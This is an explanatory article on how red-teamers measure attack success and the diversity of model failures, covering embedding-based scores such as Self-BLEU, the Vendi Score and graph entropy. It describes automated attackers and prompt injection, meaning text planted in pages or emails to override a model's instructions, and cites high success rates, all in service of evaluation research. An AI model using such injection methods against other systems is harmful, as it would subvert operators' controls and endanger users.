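# Measuring diversity and outliers among model outputs in red teaming

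## What red-teamers measure besides the attack success rate

Red teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it fail. Developers red-team chatbots, image generators and AI agents (models that act through software, such as by sending email or editing files) before release so that they can fix the problems testers find. A red-teamer writes an attack, an input meant to make the model under test, called the target model, fail. The target model returns an output, which can be text, an image or an action. A rater (a person) or a judge (another model) then labels the output as a failure or as acceptable. The standard summary of many such trials is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks in which the target model failed.

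The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show how many different failures the attacks uncovered, or whether one odd output among thousands points to a failure nobody has described. Other measures do, including some borrowed from ecology and economics, but red-teamers use them much less. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR and only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks.

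### Red teaming by hand and by machine

In manual red teaming, people write the attacks. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside experts. Staff choose testers to suit the risks they want to examine, decide which version of the model the testers will see, and supply an interface and instructions. Testers usually record each input with its output, a category, a risk level and their reasons for it. Staff then decide whether each example breaks an existing policy. Some of the inputs become seeds for an automatic test that OpenAI can repeat on later models.

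In automated red teaming, a model writes the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot called Dialogue-Prompted Gopher. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Machine attackers have since become far stronger. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for making other models fail. It specializes in prompt injection, which uses text designed to override the instructions a model is supposed to follow, often placed in a web page, email or file that the model reads. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from an earlier public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

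Automated attackers can clearly produce more attacks than people can, but diversity has been their weakness. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) noted that they often repeated known strategies or found new ones that did not work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that even GPT-Red does not consider.

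### What the attack success rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure how many different weaknesses a campaign finds. Suppose two campaigns each send 1,000 attacks to the same chatbot and each produces 50 failures, for an ASR of 5%. In the first campaign, the chatbot turns insulting whenever someone asks about its mistakes, and all 50 successful attacks are rewordings of that question, so the developer has one problem to fix. In the second, each successful attack exposes a different problem, such as insulting the user, inventing a phone number, or copying a passage from the training data.

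The rate is also less simple than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many studies count the share of attack *goals* met, and that some of these count a goal as met if any one of many tries succeeds. Repetition alone then raises the figure. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability

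1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

One published comparison gave attack success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the 89% came from the best of 392 outputs per goal and the 31% from a single output. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting both the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of iterations with at least one success.

The judge matters as well. If α is the true failure rate, the ASR that a judge will report on average is

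expected ASR = (share of true failures caught) × α + (share of acceptable outputs wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two target models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If the judge catches 90% of one model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable outputs, that model's expected attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the other model, its expected ASR is 46%. The reported rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally unsafe.

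The measured attack success rate can vary with the labelling method. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic methods to the same 520 outputs from Llama-3-8B, an open model made by Meta, and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human rater put the rate at 5.0%. One moderation tool flagged some plain refusals, mostly replies to requests about bombs or weapons. Such errors also affect any diversity score computed on the successful attacks, since a refusal mislabelled as a success can look like a new kind of failure.

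### Attacks, outputs and kinds of failure

A red-teamer who reports "diversity" may mean the diversity of the attacks, of the outputs, or of the kinds of failure, and a test set can be high on one and low on another. Perez and colleagues give an example of two questions with little in common, one about what the chatbot loved about the user and the other about what advice it would give to someone travelling into the past. Both drew a reply containing the word "idiot". A diversity score computed on the attacks would treat these as two very different items, but a list of failures would count them as one.

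Conversely, of two almost identical requests for the chatbot's phone number, one produced a hospital's number and the other a private person's. Giving out the hospital's number burdens a public service, while giving out the private number breaches that person's privacy. Even repeating an attack exactly can produce different failures, because chatbots usually generate their words partly at random.

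The number of kinds of failure found also depends on what the red-teamer looks for. Perez and colleagues searched the replies to the same half-million questions for runs of 13 words from the training data and found 1,709 leaks. A red-teamer who checked only for offensive language would have recorded none of them as leaks.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a red-teaming system for AI agents, keeps separate diversity scores for the consequence of a confirmed failure (such as stolen credentials), the method of attack, and the location of the planted text (such as an email body or an attached file). A campaign could score high on location and low on consequence if text planted in many places always led to the same theft.

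Most published diversity scores measure only the attacks, and they don't necessarily rise or fall with the attack success rate. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many attack methods under the same conditions, includes one method that succeeded 97.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but had a diversity score of only 0.174. Scores above 0.70 count as high in this framework. Another method, which *OpenRT* describes as high in diversity, succeeded 11% of the time.

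### Embeddings and cosine distance

To measure how different two texts are, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a neural network produces from the text. The network is trained to give similar texts similar lists, so that when each list is treated as a point in space, similar texts lie close together. Images can also be converted into embeddings.

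The usual measure of separation is cosine distance. Picture each embedding as an arrow from the origin to its point. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, with θ the angle between their arrows,

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Arrows in the same direction have distance 0, arrows at right angles have distance 1, and opposite arrows have distance 2. In a toy example with two-number embeddings, a polite reply about a refund is (1, 0), a rude reply about a refund is (0.8, 0.6), and a bare insult is (0, 1). The distance is 0.2 between the polite and rude replies, 0.4 between the rude reply and the insult, and 1 between the polite reply and the insult.

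Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* that embeddings can represent meaning or style, so two harmful replies may be close together under one embedding network and far apart under another. Distance also does not guarantee a difference that a red-teamer cares about. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) cautions that attacks selected for distant embeddings do not necessarily differ in attack style or risk category.

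### Variety, balance and disparity

Distances describe pairs of items. For a whole set, *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (Stirling, 2007) separates three properties, each necessary for diversity but not sufficient alone. Variety is the number of kinds present. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Three imaginary campaigns with 100 failures each show how these properties can diverge.

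| Campaign | Failures found | Variety | Balance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 insults, 50 leaked phone numbers | 2 | high | high |
| B | 97 insults, 1 leaked phone number, 1 false medical claim, 1 copied poem | 4 | low | high |
| C | 25 insults each about looks, age, job and intelligence | 4 | high | low |

No campaign here is the most diverse by every measure. A developer who wants to know which kinds of failure are possible would probably learn most from B, although its failures are almost all alike. A score that weights balance heavily would rank B last.

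Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, observes that an increase in any one of these three properties raises overall diversity, and that variety cannot exceed the number of types in the classification. A classification with a single heading for insults would therefore reduce campaign C's variety from 4 to 1.

### Outliers, rare outputs and harmful outputs

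Diversity scores describe a set of outputs, but red-teamers also care about single outputs that may be the first sign of an unknown failure. One place to look is among the outliers, the outputs that lie far from the others in a stated comparison set, though these are not necessarily harmful or improbable under the model.

Suppose a pharmacy chatbot receives 10,000 questions about the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, and nearly every output gives the standard 4 grams. One customer asks in Welsh and the model answers in Welsh. If the embedding reflects language, this output is an outlier, although it is harmless and expected for a Welsh question. Another output gives 40 grams, which is a rare and dangerous error. It differs from the usual answer by only one character, so its embedding probably lies among the others. The warning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol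 is missing from 6,000 outputs. This omission is common and typical, but it could lead to an overdose.

A search for outliers would probably flag the Welsh answer and miss both of the dangerous ones. The result would also depend on the comparison set, since the Welsh answer would look ordinary among other Welsh answers. Perez and colleagues advised examining small groups of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that few test questions expose may be more common among real users.

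### Early measurements in red teaming

Researchers measured the diversity of texts by word overlap and by embeddings before 2022, when two red-teaming papers applied these tools to attacks. Perez and colleagues measured how much the wording of their machine-written questions overlapped. When they trained the attacking model with rewards for drawing offensive replies, its success rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. They also used embeddings to group the questions that drew offensive replies before this training into 100 clusters, to see what kinds of questions they were.

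In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks written by 324 crowdworkers. They embedded the transcripts, compressed the embeddings to two dimensions and labelled the visible clusters by hand. Besides expected clusters, such as attempts to elicit offensive language, they found a small cluster of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation and another about animal abuse.

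The attacks were less diverse than one would expect from the size of the collection. About 80% of them came from roughly 50 workers, some of whom filled in the same template repeatedly, which paid better than inventing new attacks. Whole types of attack were missing. Nobody had attacked the models' ability to write programs, although their training data included Python code, and in informal tests Ganguli and colleagues found successful attacks of a type absent from the data. A map of the collected attacks cannot show types of attack that nobody tried. The researchers thought their attacks were more diverse than those in an earlier dataset, but said they had not quantified this.

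### Why the measurements matter

Successful attacks often become training data, so their diversity affects what the next model learns to resist. Wallace and colleagues write that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a limited dataset and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) similarly argues that when an attacker repeats itself, the model in training sees a narrower range of failures. In Tava's experiment, the attacks became more alike as their success rate rose. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.6 model on attacks from GPT-Red, so the model could remain vulnerable to kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't produce. The evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are diverse is thin. Wallace and colleagues base their claim of strong diversity on "qualitative inspection", supported by a test of an early version in which attacks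 found against one model often failed against eight others.

Diversity matters just as much when the attacks serve as a test, because a test that omits a kind of attack overstates robustness. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of prompt injection that, according to OpenAI, had success rates that reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. Any test without that class would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was. GPT-5.6 resists about 96% of such attacks, but its results still vary with the contents of the test. It withstood every attack in a set written by people for the earlier competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. On attacks and scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training, its robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The gap is partly due to the difficulty of the withheld attacks, which included the strongest half of one collection, and partly due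 to labelling errors.

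## Diversity scores computed from word overlap and embeddings

A diversity score turns a set of texts into one number, so a red-teamer can tell whether one campaign produced more varied failures than another. Researchers have proposed dozens of these scores, which often rank the same sets differently because they measure different things.

As a simplified example, suppose a chatbot produced ten harmful outputs: the same insult six times, the same leaked phone number three times, and one false medical claim. Suppose also that the three kinds share no words and that their embeddings are at right angles to each other. The cosine distance is then 0 between identical outputs and 1 between outputs of different kinds.

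### Self-BLEU

BLEU is a measure from machine translation. It rates a text from 0 to 1 by how many of its words and short runs of words also occur in one or more reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a platform for testing text generators, turned BLEU into a diversity measure by rating each text in a set against all the others:

Self-BLEU = (1/n) × Σ BLEU(one text, the other n − 1 texts).

A high Self-BLEU means low diversity, so red-teaming papers often report 1 − Self-BLEU. In the example, each insult and each phone number has an exact copy elsewhere in the set and gets a BLEU of 1, while the medical claim gets 0. Self-BLEU is therefore 0.9 and the diversity score is 0.1.

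*PersonaTeaming* also uses the name Self-BLEU, but its version compares attacks two at a time and counts only single words. The ten outputs form 45 pairs, of which 18 are identical (15 pairs of insults and 3 pairs of phone numbers). Self-BLEU is therefore 18/45 = 0.4, and the diversity score rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The score rises because this version measures how alike two texts are on average, while the original measures whether each text has a close match anywhere in the set.

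In the original version, the score also depends on the size of the set, since each added text is another possible match. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) criticized the original description for not making clear how many sentences went into the score.

Self-BLEU's main weakness is that it measures only wording. "You are a fool" and "What an idiot" have no words in common, so they count as entirely different, although a developer would treat them as one failure. Shared vocabulary can also lower the diversity score without any loss of variety that matters. In *PersonaTeaming*, attacks written in the voice of a single political strategist scored 0.553, and attacks written without a persona scored 0.592. *PersonaTeaming* attributes the drop to elements the attacks all took from the persona. The score doesn't measure whether those attacks also probed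 fewer weaknesses.

### Mean pairwise cosine distance

Embeddings allow a comparison of meaning instead of wording. The most common embedding-based score is the average distance over all pairs. For embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ,

mean pairwise distance = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j.

A high mean pairwise distance means that two outputs picked at random tend to be far apart. In the example, 27 of the 45 pairs contain outputs of different kinds, so the mean is 27/45 = 0.60.

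Friedman and Dieng (2022) pointed out in *The Vendi Score* that the mean distance becomes less informative as the number of kinds grows. If a large set is split evenly among completely different kinds, the mean distance is about 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so each doubling of the number of kinds adds half as much as the one before.

The average distance can also be higher for a few repeated extremes than for an even spread. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, placed 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Four copies at each corner gave an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while 16 different points spread across the square gave 0.71. A red-teamer who chose outputs to maximize this score could end up with many copies of a few extreme ones.

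### Nearest neighbours and spanning trees

Chamfer distance uses only each output's nearest neighbour:

Chamfer distance = (1/n) × Σ (distance from output i to the output closest to it).

A high value means that even the most similar outputs are far apart. In the example, nine outputs have an exact copy at distance 0 and the medical claim has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the score is 0.1. Nine insults and one medical claim would also score 0.1, even though that set has no leaked phone number. Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, two copies each of eight different points score 0, lower than 15 copies of one point plus a single different point. If the red-teamer deletes exact copies before scoring, the Chamfer distance of the ten-output example rises from 0.1 to 1.

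A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the outputs, directly or through one another, and its total length is the score. In the example, links between copies have length 0 and two links of length 1 join the three kinds, so the score is 2. Three wholly different kinds give the same score whether the group sizes are 6, 3 and 1 or 8, 1 and 1. The score therefore reflects variety and disparity but not balance, at least when the copies are exact.

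The tree's length can also fail to reflect gaps between outputs. Four outputs at positions 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a line have a tree of length 1, and so do four outputs at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which cover the line much better. Because the length is a sum, it is unsuitable for comparing sets of different sizes.

### Graph entropy

Graph entropy measures how evenly the distances from each output are distributed. For output i, divide its distance to every other output by the total of those distances. The resulting shares *p*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. Then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal, and add up the results for all outputs:

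graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ.

Each insult in the example is at distance 1 from four outputs and at distance 0 from its five copies, which gives four equal shares and an entropy of ln 4 = 1.386. Each phone number is at distance 1 from seven outputs (ln 7 = 1.946), and the medical claim is at distance 1 from nine (ln 9 = 2.197). The entropies sum to 6 × 1.386 + 3 × 1.946 + 2.197 = 16.35.

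A high value means that the distances between outputs are even, not that they are large. Ten outputs get the maximum score for ten, 21.97, whether they are all 0.001 apart or all 1 apart. If all ten are identical, the formula divides zero by zero.

Raw scores on real text are also hard to interpret. In the paper on *emb-diversity*, a software package for computing these scores, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) measured 1,000 lines of news and then mixtures of the same size from more sources. Graph entropy was 6,898.4 for news alone and 6,902.2 for a mixture of four sources; the maximum possible was 6,906.8. Adding scientific abstracts to the news lowered it slightly, to 6,897.5. The mean pairwise distance rose at every step, from 0.812 to 0.952. Despite its narrow range, graph entropy did best overall when Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on sets of known diversity.

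### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score adapts a measure of diversity from ecology. Ecologists express a forest's diversity as an effective number, the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse. This number reflects how evenly the species are represented as well as how many there are. The Vendi Score does the same for any set of items, without requiring anyone to sort them into categories first.

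It takes four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of outputs, with 1 for identical outputs. For embeddings this is usually the cosine.
2. Arrange the similarities in an n × n table, or matrix, and divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches certain lists of numbers without otherwise changing them. These eigenvalues are never negative and they add up to 1.
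4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), the exponential of their Shannon entropy.

In the example, the matrix has a 6 × 6 block, a 3 × 3 block and a single entry, all filled with 0.1, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the matrix by a list with a 1 for each insult and a 0 for every other output gives 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 for each insult and 0 for the rest. This is the original list multiplied by 0.6, so 0.6 is an eigenvalue. In the same way, the 3 × 3 block and the single entry give eigenvalues of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining seven eigenvalues are 0. The entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.898, and the Vendi Score is e^0.898 = 2.45.

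The eigenvalues match the shares of the three kinds exactly. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved that this always happens when outputs are identical within groups and completely dissimilar between them. Applying the entropy formula to category labels would then give the same answer. Unlike that method, the Vendi Score also works when outputs are partly similar and nobody has labelled them.

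A score of 2.45 means the set is as diverse as one with 2.45 equally common, wholly different outputs. The score ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to n.

The Vendi Score can also distinguish between sets that have the same mean pairwise distance but combine features differently. Suppose topic and tone each account for half of the similarity between two outputs. One set contains a polite medical error, a rude medical error, a polite legal error and a rude legal error. Another contains two polite medical errors and two rude legal errors. Both sets have a mean pairwise distance of 0.67, but the Vendi Score is 2.83 for the first and 2 for the second.

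One flaw of the Vendi Score is that it can fall when outputs move apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed three points on a circle and moved one of them away from the other two, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. Two of the points were already more than a right angle apart, and the move brought them closer to pointing in opposite directions. Opposite embeddings lie along the same line, and the eigenvalues used to compute the score don't distinguish between the two directions along it. Two exactly opposite embeddings therefore have a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two copies of one output, although their cosine distance is the largest possible.

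### How the order q weights rare outputs

The ordinary Vendi Score gives each kind a weight in proportion to how common it is. This is a problem for red-teamers, who may care most about a failure that appeared once. Pasarkar and Dieng therefore generalized the score with a setting *q*, called the order:

Vendi Score of order q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)), summed over the eigenvalues above zero.

The formula has no value at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches the ordinary Vendi Score. Low orders give more weight to rare features and high orders to common ones, as Nguyen and Dieng (2025), in *Vendi Information Gain*, summarize it. At q = 0, the score is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and at q = ∞ it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the ten outputs, the results are:

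| Order q | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 3 | 2.68 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 1.67 |

The choice of q matters more in larger sets. Suppose 999 of 1,000 outputs are identical refusals and one is a completely different, harmful reply. The ordinary Vendi Score is 1.008, which rounds to 1, while the score at q = 0.1 is 1.57.

Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an order q between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of image generators, and the infinite order for detecting duplicated and memorized images. But a low order also magnifies trivial differences. Ten outputs that are all 0.01 apart, such as rewordings of one sentence, have an ordinary Vendi Score of 1.07 and a score of 6.66 at q = 0.1. A red-teamer who lowers q to catch rare failures therefore risks counting paraphrases as new failures, so it is better to report the score at more than one order.

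### Sets with the same average distance

The mean pairwise distance can be the same for two sets of outputs that contain different numbers of distinct failures. Consider a set of ten outputs with five copies of an insult and five copies of a leaked phone number. The 25 pairs that match an insult with a phone number are at distance 1, and the 20 pairs of identical outputs are at distance 0, so the mean is 25/45 = 0.556. In a second set, all ten outputs differ and every pair is 0.556 apart, which gives the same mean. The developer has two failures to look at in the first set and perhaps ten in the second.

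| Score | Groups of 6, 3 and 1 | Two groups of 5 | Ten outputs, all 0.556 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Chamfer distance | 0.10 | 0 | 0.556 |
| Spanning-tree length | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Graph entropy | 16.35 | 16.09 | 21.97 |
| Vendi Score (q = 1) | 2.45 | 2 | 6 |
| Vendi Score (q = ∞) | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |

The two groups of five have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5, which give a Vendi Score of 2. The equally spaced set has one eigenvalue of 0.5, for what all ten outputs have in common, and nine eigenvalues of 1/18, for what is particular to each. These give a score of exactly 6. The infinite-order score depends only on the largest eigenvalue, so it is 2 for both sets and, like the average, does not distinguish them.

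A little algebra explains why the average can't separate the two sets. If every embedding has length 1, then

mean pairwise distance = 1 − (‖*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ‖² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

For a fixed number of outputs, the score depends only on the length of the sum of their embeddings. The squared length is 50 for both sets, so both score 1 − 40/90 = 0.556. Any ten outputs with the same length of sum would get this score, whether they were clumped or evenly spread.

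### Four families and their confusing names

Su and colleagues sorted 21 embedding-based measures into four families according to the main step in the calculation.

| Family | Main step | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Combine the pairwise distances directly | 8 | Mean pairwise distance, Chamfer distance |
| Geometry | Measure the extent or volume of the cloud of points | 6 | Convex hull volume, cluster inertia |
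| Distribution | Measure how evenly the points or similarities are spread | 5 | Vendi Score |
| Graph | Treat the outputs as a network and measure it | 2 | Spanning-tree length, graph entropy |

The geometric measures can also miss diversity. Convex hull volume is the volume of the smallest region without dents that contains every point, so points inside the region don't increase it. To compute cluster inertia, the red-teamer sorts the points into a chosen number of clusters and adds up the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. With three clusters, the ten-output example scores 0, the same as ten copies of one insult.

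The boundaries between families are partly a matter of judgement, and Su and colleagues concede that graph entropy could also count as a distribution-based measure. Measures in the same family can also detect different things. Mean pairwise distance and Chamfer distance belong to the same family, but only Chamfer distance distinguishes the two sets that both have a mean pairwise distance of 0.556.

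Names are an even worse guide. Mean pairwise cosine distance is called "SBERT diversity" in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) and "Embedding Diversity" in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025). Su and colleagues found that one paper used "Remote-Clique" for the mean of the distances and another used it for their sum. For the ten outputs, the mean is 0.6 and the sum is 27.

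"Normalized Vendi Score" is just as ambiguous. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) subtracts 1 from the score and divides by n − 1, so the result runs from 0 to 1. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), the result for ten items runs from 0.1 to 1, the range that dividing the score by ten would give. The example scores 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.25 on the 0.1-to-1 scale.

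In red teaming, "diversity score" can refer to quite different measures. *PersonaTeaming* computes it from shared words. *AutoRed* (2025), a system that generates attacks automatically, computes it as 1 minus the average cosine similarity over selected pairs. A pair can be two generated attacks, or an attack and the seed text it started from. When the pairs include seeds, the score measures how far the attacks are from their seeds, so ten copies of one attack could still score well.

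### The choice of embedding

The same formula also gives different numbers with different embeddings. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) therefore treats absolute Vendi Scores as dependent on the embedding model and compares systems only under a single model.

Rankings by diversity score can be more stable across embedding models than the scores themselves. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) computed Vendi Scores for generated ideas with five embedding models. The main model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the other models, where 1 means identical order.

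That agreement doesn't extend to embeddings that represent something other than meaning. In *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The Vendi Scores were close with an embedding of meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models), but with an embedding of writing style, the score for people was about twice the score for the models (3.3 and 1.57).

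### Computing cost

Scores that compare every pair of outputs become slow on large sets, because ten times as many outputs make about a hundred times as many pairs. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls Self-BLEU intractable for large collections for this reason. The half-million questions that Perez and colleagues generated would form about 125 billion pairs.

For 10,000 texts with embeddings of 384 numbers, Su and colleagues needed about 10 seconds to compute the mean pairwise distance, 11 for graph entropy, 34 for the spanning tree and 0.3 for the Vendi Score. The Vendi Score is this fast because, when the similarities are cosines, a 384 × 384 matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full n × n similarity matrix. Finding the eigenvalues of the full matrix would take much longer, and that time grows eightfold when n doubles.

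Memory can limit these calculations before running time does. In the *emb-diversity* tests, the spanning-tree calculation failed on 100,000 items on a cluster with 200 gigabytes of memory. Anyone using it on a collection of that size would have to measure a sample instead.

### Whether a better score is possible

Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three requirements for any diversity score on a set of fixed size. Increasing a distance should increase the score (monotonicity). Replacing a distinct item with a copy of another should lower it (uniqueness). A tiny change in the distances should never make the score jump (continuity). None of the 14 existing measures they examined met all three. The mean pairwise distance fails uniqueness, and the Vendi Score fails both uniqueness and monotonicity. They constructed two new measures that meet all three requirements, but computing them exactly is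 NP-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large sets in general.

Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a more practical answer for points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, which includes embeddings. Their method places an identical mound of volume 1 over each point and measures the total volume that the mounds cover, counting overlaps once. Copies add nothing, and distant points add almost 1 each. For two points at a distance r, the score is

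1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²),

where σ is a setting that determines how far apart points must be to count as distinct. Two embeddings of length 1 at right angles are √2 apart, so they score 1.58 when σ = 1 and 1.99 when σ = 0.1. Exact computation is practical only in up to three dimensions, but a random sampling method gives a close approximation in any number of dimensions, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of points. For distances that don't come from points in Euclidean space, the problem remains open.

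Red-teamers may not want all three requirements, however. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that a score with uniqueness and continuity can't depend on which items the copies duplicate, so groups of 6, 3 and 1 must score the same as groups of 4, 3 and 3. That suits a red-teamer who wants to know how many different failures a campaign found, because repeating a known failure shouldn't change the answer. The ordinary Vendi Score is more useful for checking whether one failure dominates the results, since it rises from 2.45 to 2.97 when the groups become more even.

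## How well the scores register differences that matter

A diversity score is useful to a red-teamer only if it rises when a set of outputs becomes more varied. Counterexamples with a few points on a circle reveal flaws in a formula, but not how much those flaws matter on real text. To find out, Su and colleagues built EmbDivBench, a benchmark that tests 21 embedding-based scores on datasets whose ranking by diversity is known.

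### How EmbDivBench works

The benchmark consists of sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items. Only one of Stirling's three properties changes along a sequence.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 categories | Equal-sized categories in 10 wider groups |
| Balance | From half of all items in one category to equal numbers in every category | 50 categories in 10 groups |
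| Disparity | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 wider groups | 50 equal-sized categories |

The number of groups measures disparity because categories in the same group are closely related. Fifty categories are more disparate when each has its own group than when each shares one of 10 groups with others.

The benchmark has two versions. The simulated version uses randomly generated points instead of text. A program picks a random centre for each group, scatters category centres around it, and scatters points around those. The other version uses sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics such as anthropology as the categories and wider domains such as the humanities as the groups. Su and colleagues converted the sentences into embeddings with MiniLM, a small model that several red-teaming papers also use.

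A score does well if it puts the five datasets in the right order. The benchmark measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse. For five datasets without ties,

ρ = 1 − (Σ d²) / 20,

where *d* is the difference between a dataset's correct rank and the rank the score gives it. A score that swaps two neighbouring datasets gets 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, and one that swaps the first and the last gets 1 − 32/20 = −0.6. Su and colleagues built each sequence five times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

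One of the researchers checked 750 of the labelled Wikipedia sentences and found that about 18% did not support their assigned topic. A sentence filed under "Prisons", for example, was about where an inventor had studied electronics. These errors were similarly common at all levels of diversity, so they probably weaken the correlations without favouring a wrong order.

### Graph entropy and mean pairwise distance

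On the simulated data, six of the 21 scores, including the Vendi Score, graph entropy and the mean pairwise distance, reached a correlation of at least 0.9 for all three properties, with little variation between seeds. None did on Wikipedia sentences, where one geometric score's correlation with disparity fell from 1.00 to 0.24. That score is based on the volume the embeddings span.

Graph entropy had the highest average over the three properties on Wikipedia, at 0.88. The best scores from the other three families averaged 0.85 (cluster inertia), 0.82 (Chamfer distance) and 0.77 (the Vendi Score). The mean pairwise distance averaged roughly half what it had in simulation, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

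Part of the reason is probably that the score changes little once there are many categories. It rises only from 0.90 with 10 equally common, completely different categories to 0.98 with 50. Chance differences in how far apart the topics lie can easily outweigh a change that small.

Graph entropy leads on EmbDivBench, but the benchmark tests only whether a score orders the datasets correctly, so it doesn't penalize graph entropy for the very narrow range of its values on real text. A red-teamer could use graph entropy to judge which of two equally large sets is more diverse, but not by how much.

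None of the 21 scores isolated a single property, in either version. To count as specific to variety, for example, a score needed a correlation of at least 0.9 with variety and between -0.2 and 0.2 with both balance and disparity. So if graph entropy rises from one campaign to the next, the second campaign may have found new kinds of failure, or the same kinds in more equal numbers.

Su and colleagues recommend Chamfer distance or the spanning tree for measuring variety, graph entropy for balance, and the spanning tree for disparity. Their advice on disparity has the weakest support, since the spanning tree's correlation averaged only 0.70 across three embedding models.

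### Differences between the benchmark and red-teaming data

Red-teaming sets are often far smaller than 10,000 items. Tava measured diversity among eight attacks per goal, which form 28 pairs. *PLAGUE* (2025), a system that attacks over several messages, makes three tries at each goal and measures diversity for every goal with at least two successes, so each score is based on either one distance or three. Some of the benchmark's settings are also unsuitable for sets this small. Su and colleagues computed cluster inertia with 200 clusters, but in a set of 200 or fewer outputs, every output could have its own cluster, which would make the score zero.

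*PLAGUE* also embeds longer texts, whole dialogues between the attacker and the target model, whereas the Wikipedia sentences have 100 to 300 characters. Su and colleagues note that paragraphs and documents would need a different procedure, such as averaging the embeddings of their parts, and they leave open whether their results would hold for such texts.

Items also differ less in red teaming. Su and colleagues chose Wikipedia topics whose names lay far apart, but red-teamers often compare attacks that share a goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), for example, computes the mean pairwise similarity of successful attacks separately for each goal, using MiniLM embeddings. Mean pairwise distance did poorly with these embeddings even on the well-separated topics.

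The benchmark's steps are also large, with each step along the variety sequence adding ten topics of at least 200 sentences each. A red-teamer may need a score that responds to one new failure among thousands of familiar ones, and EmbDivBench doesn't test for that.

### How the embedding determines which differences count

No formula can tell two outputs apart if the embedding model places them at the same point.

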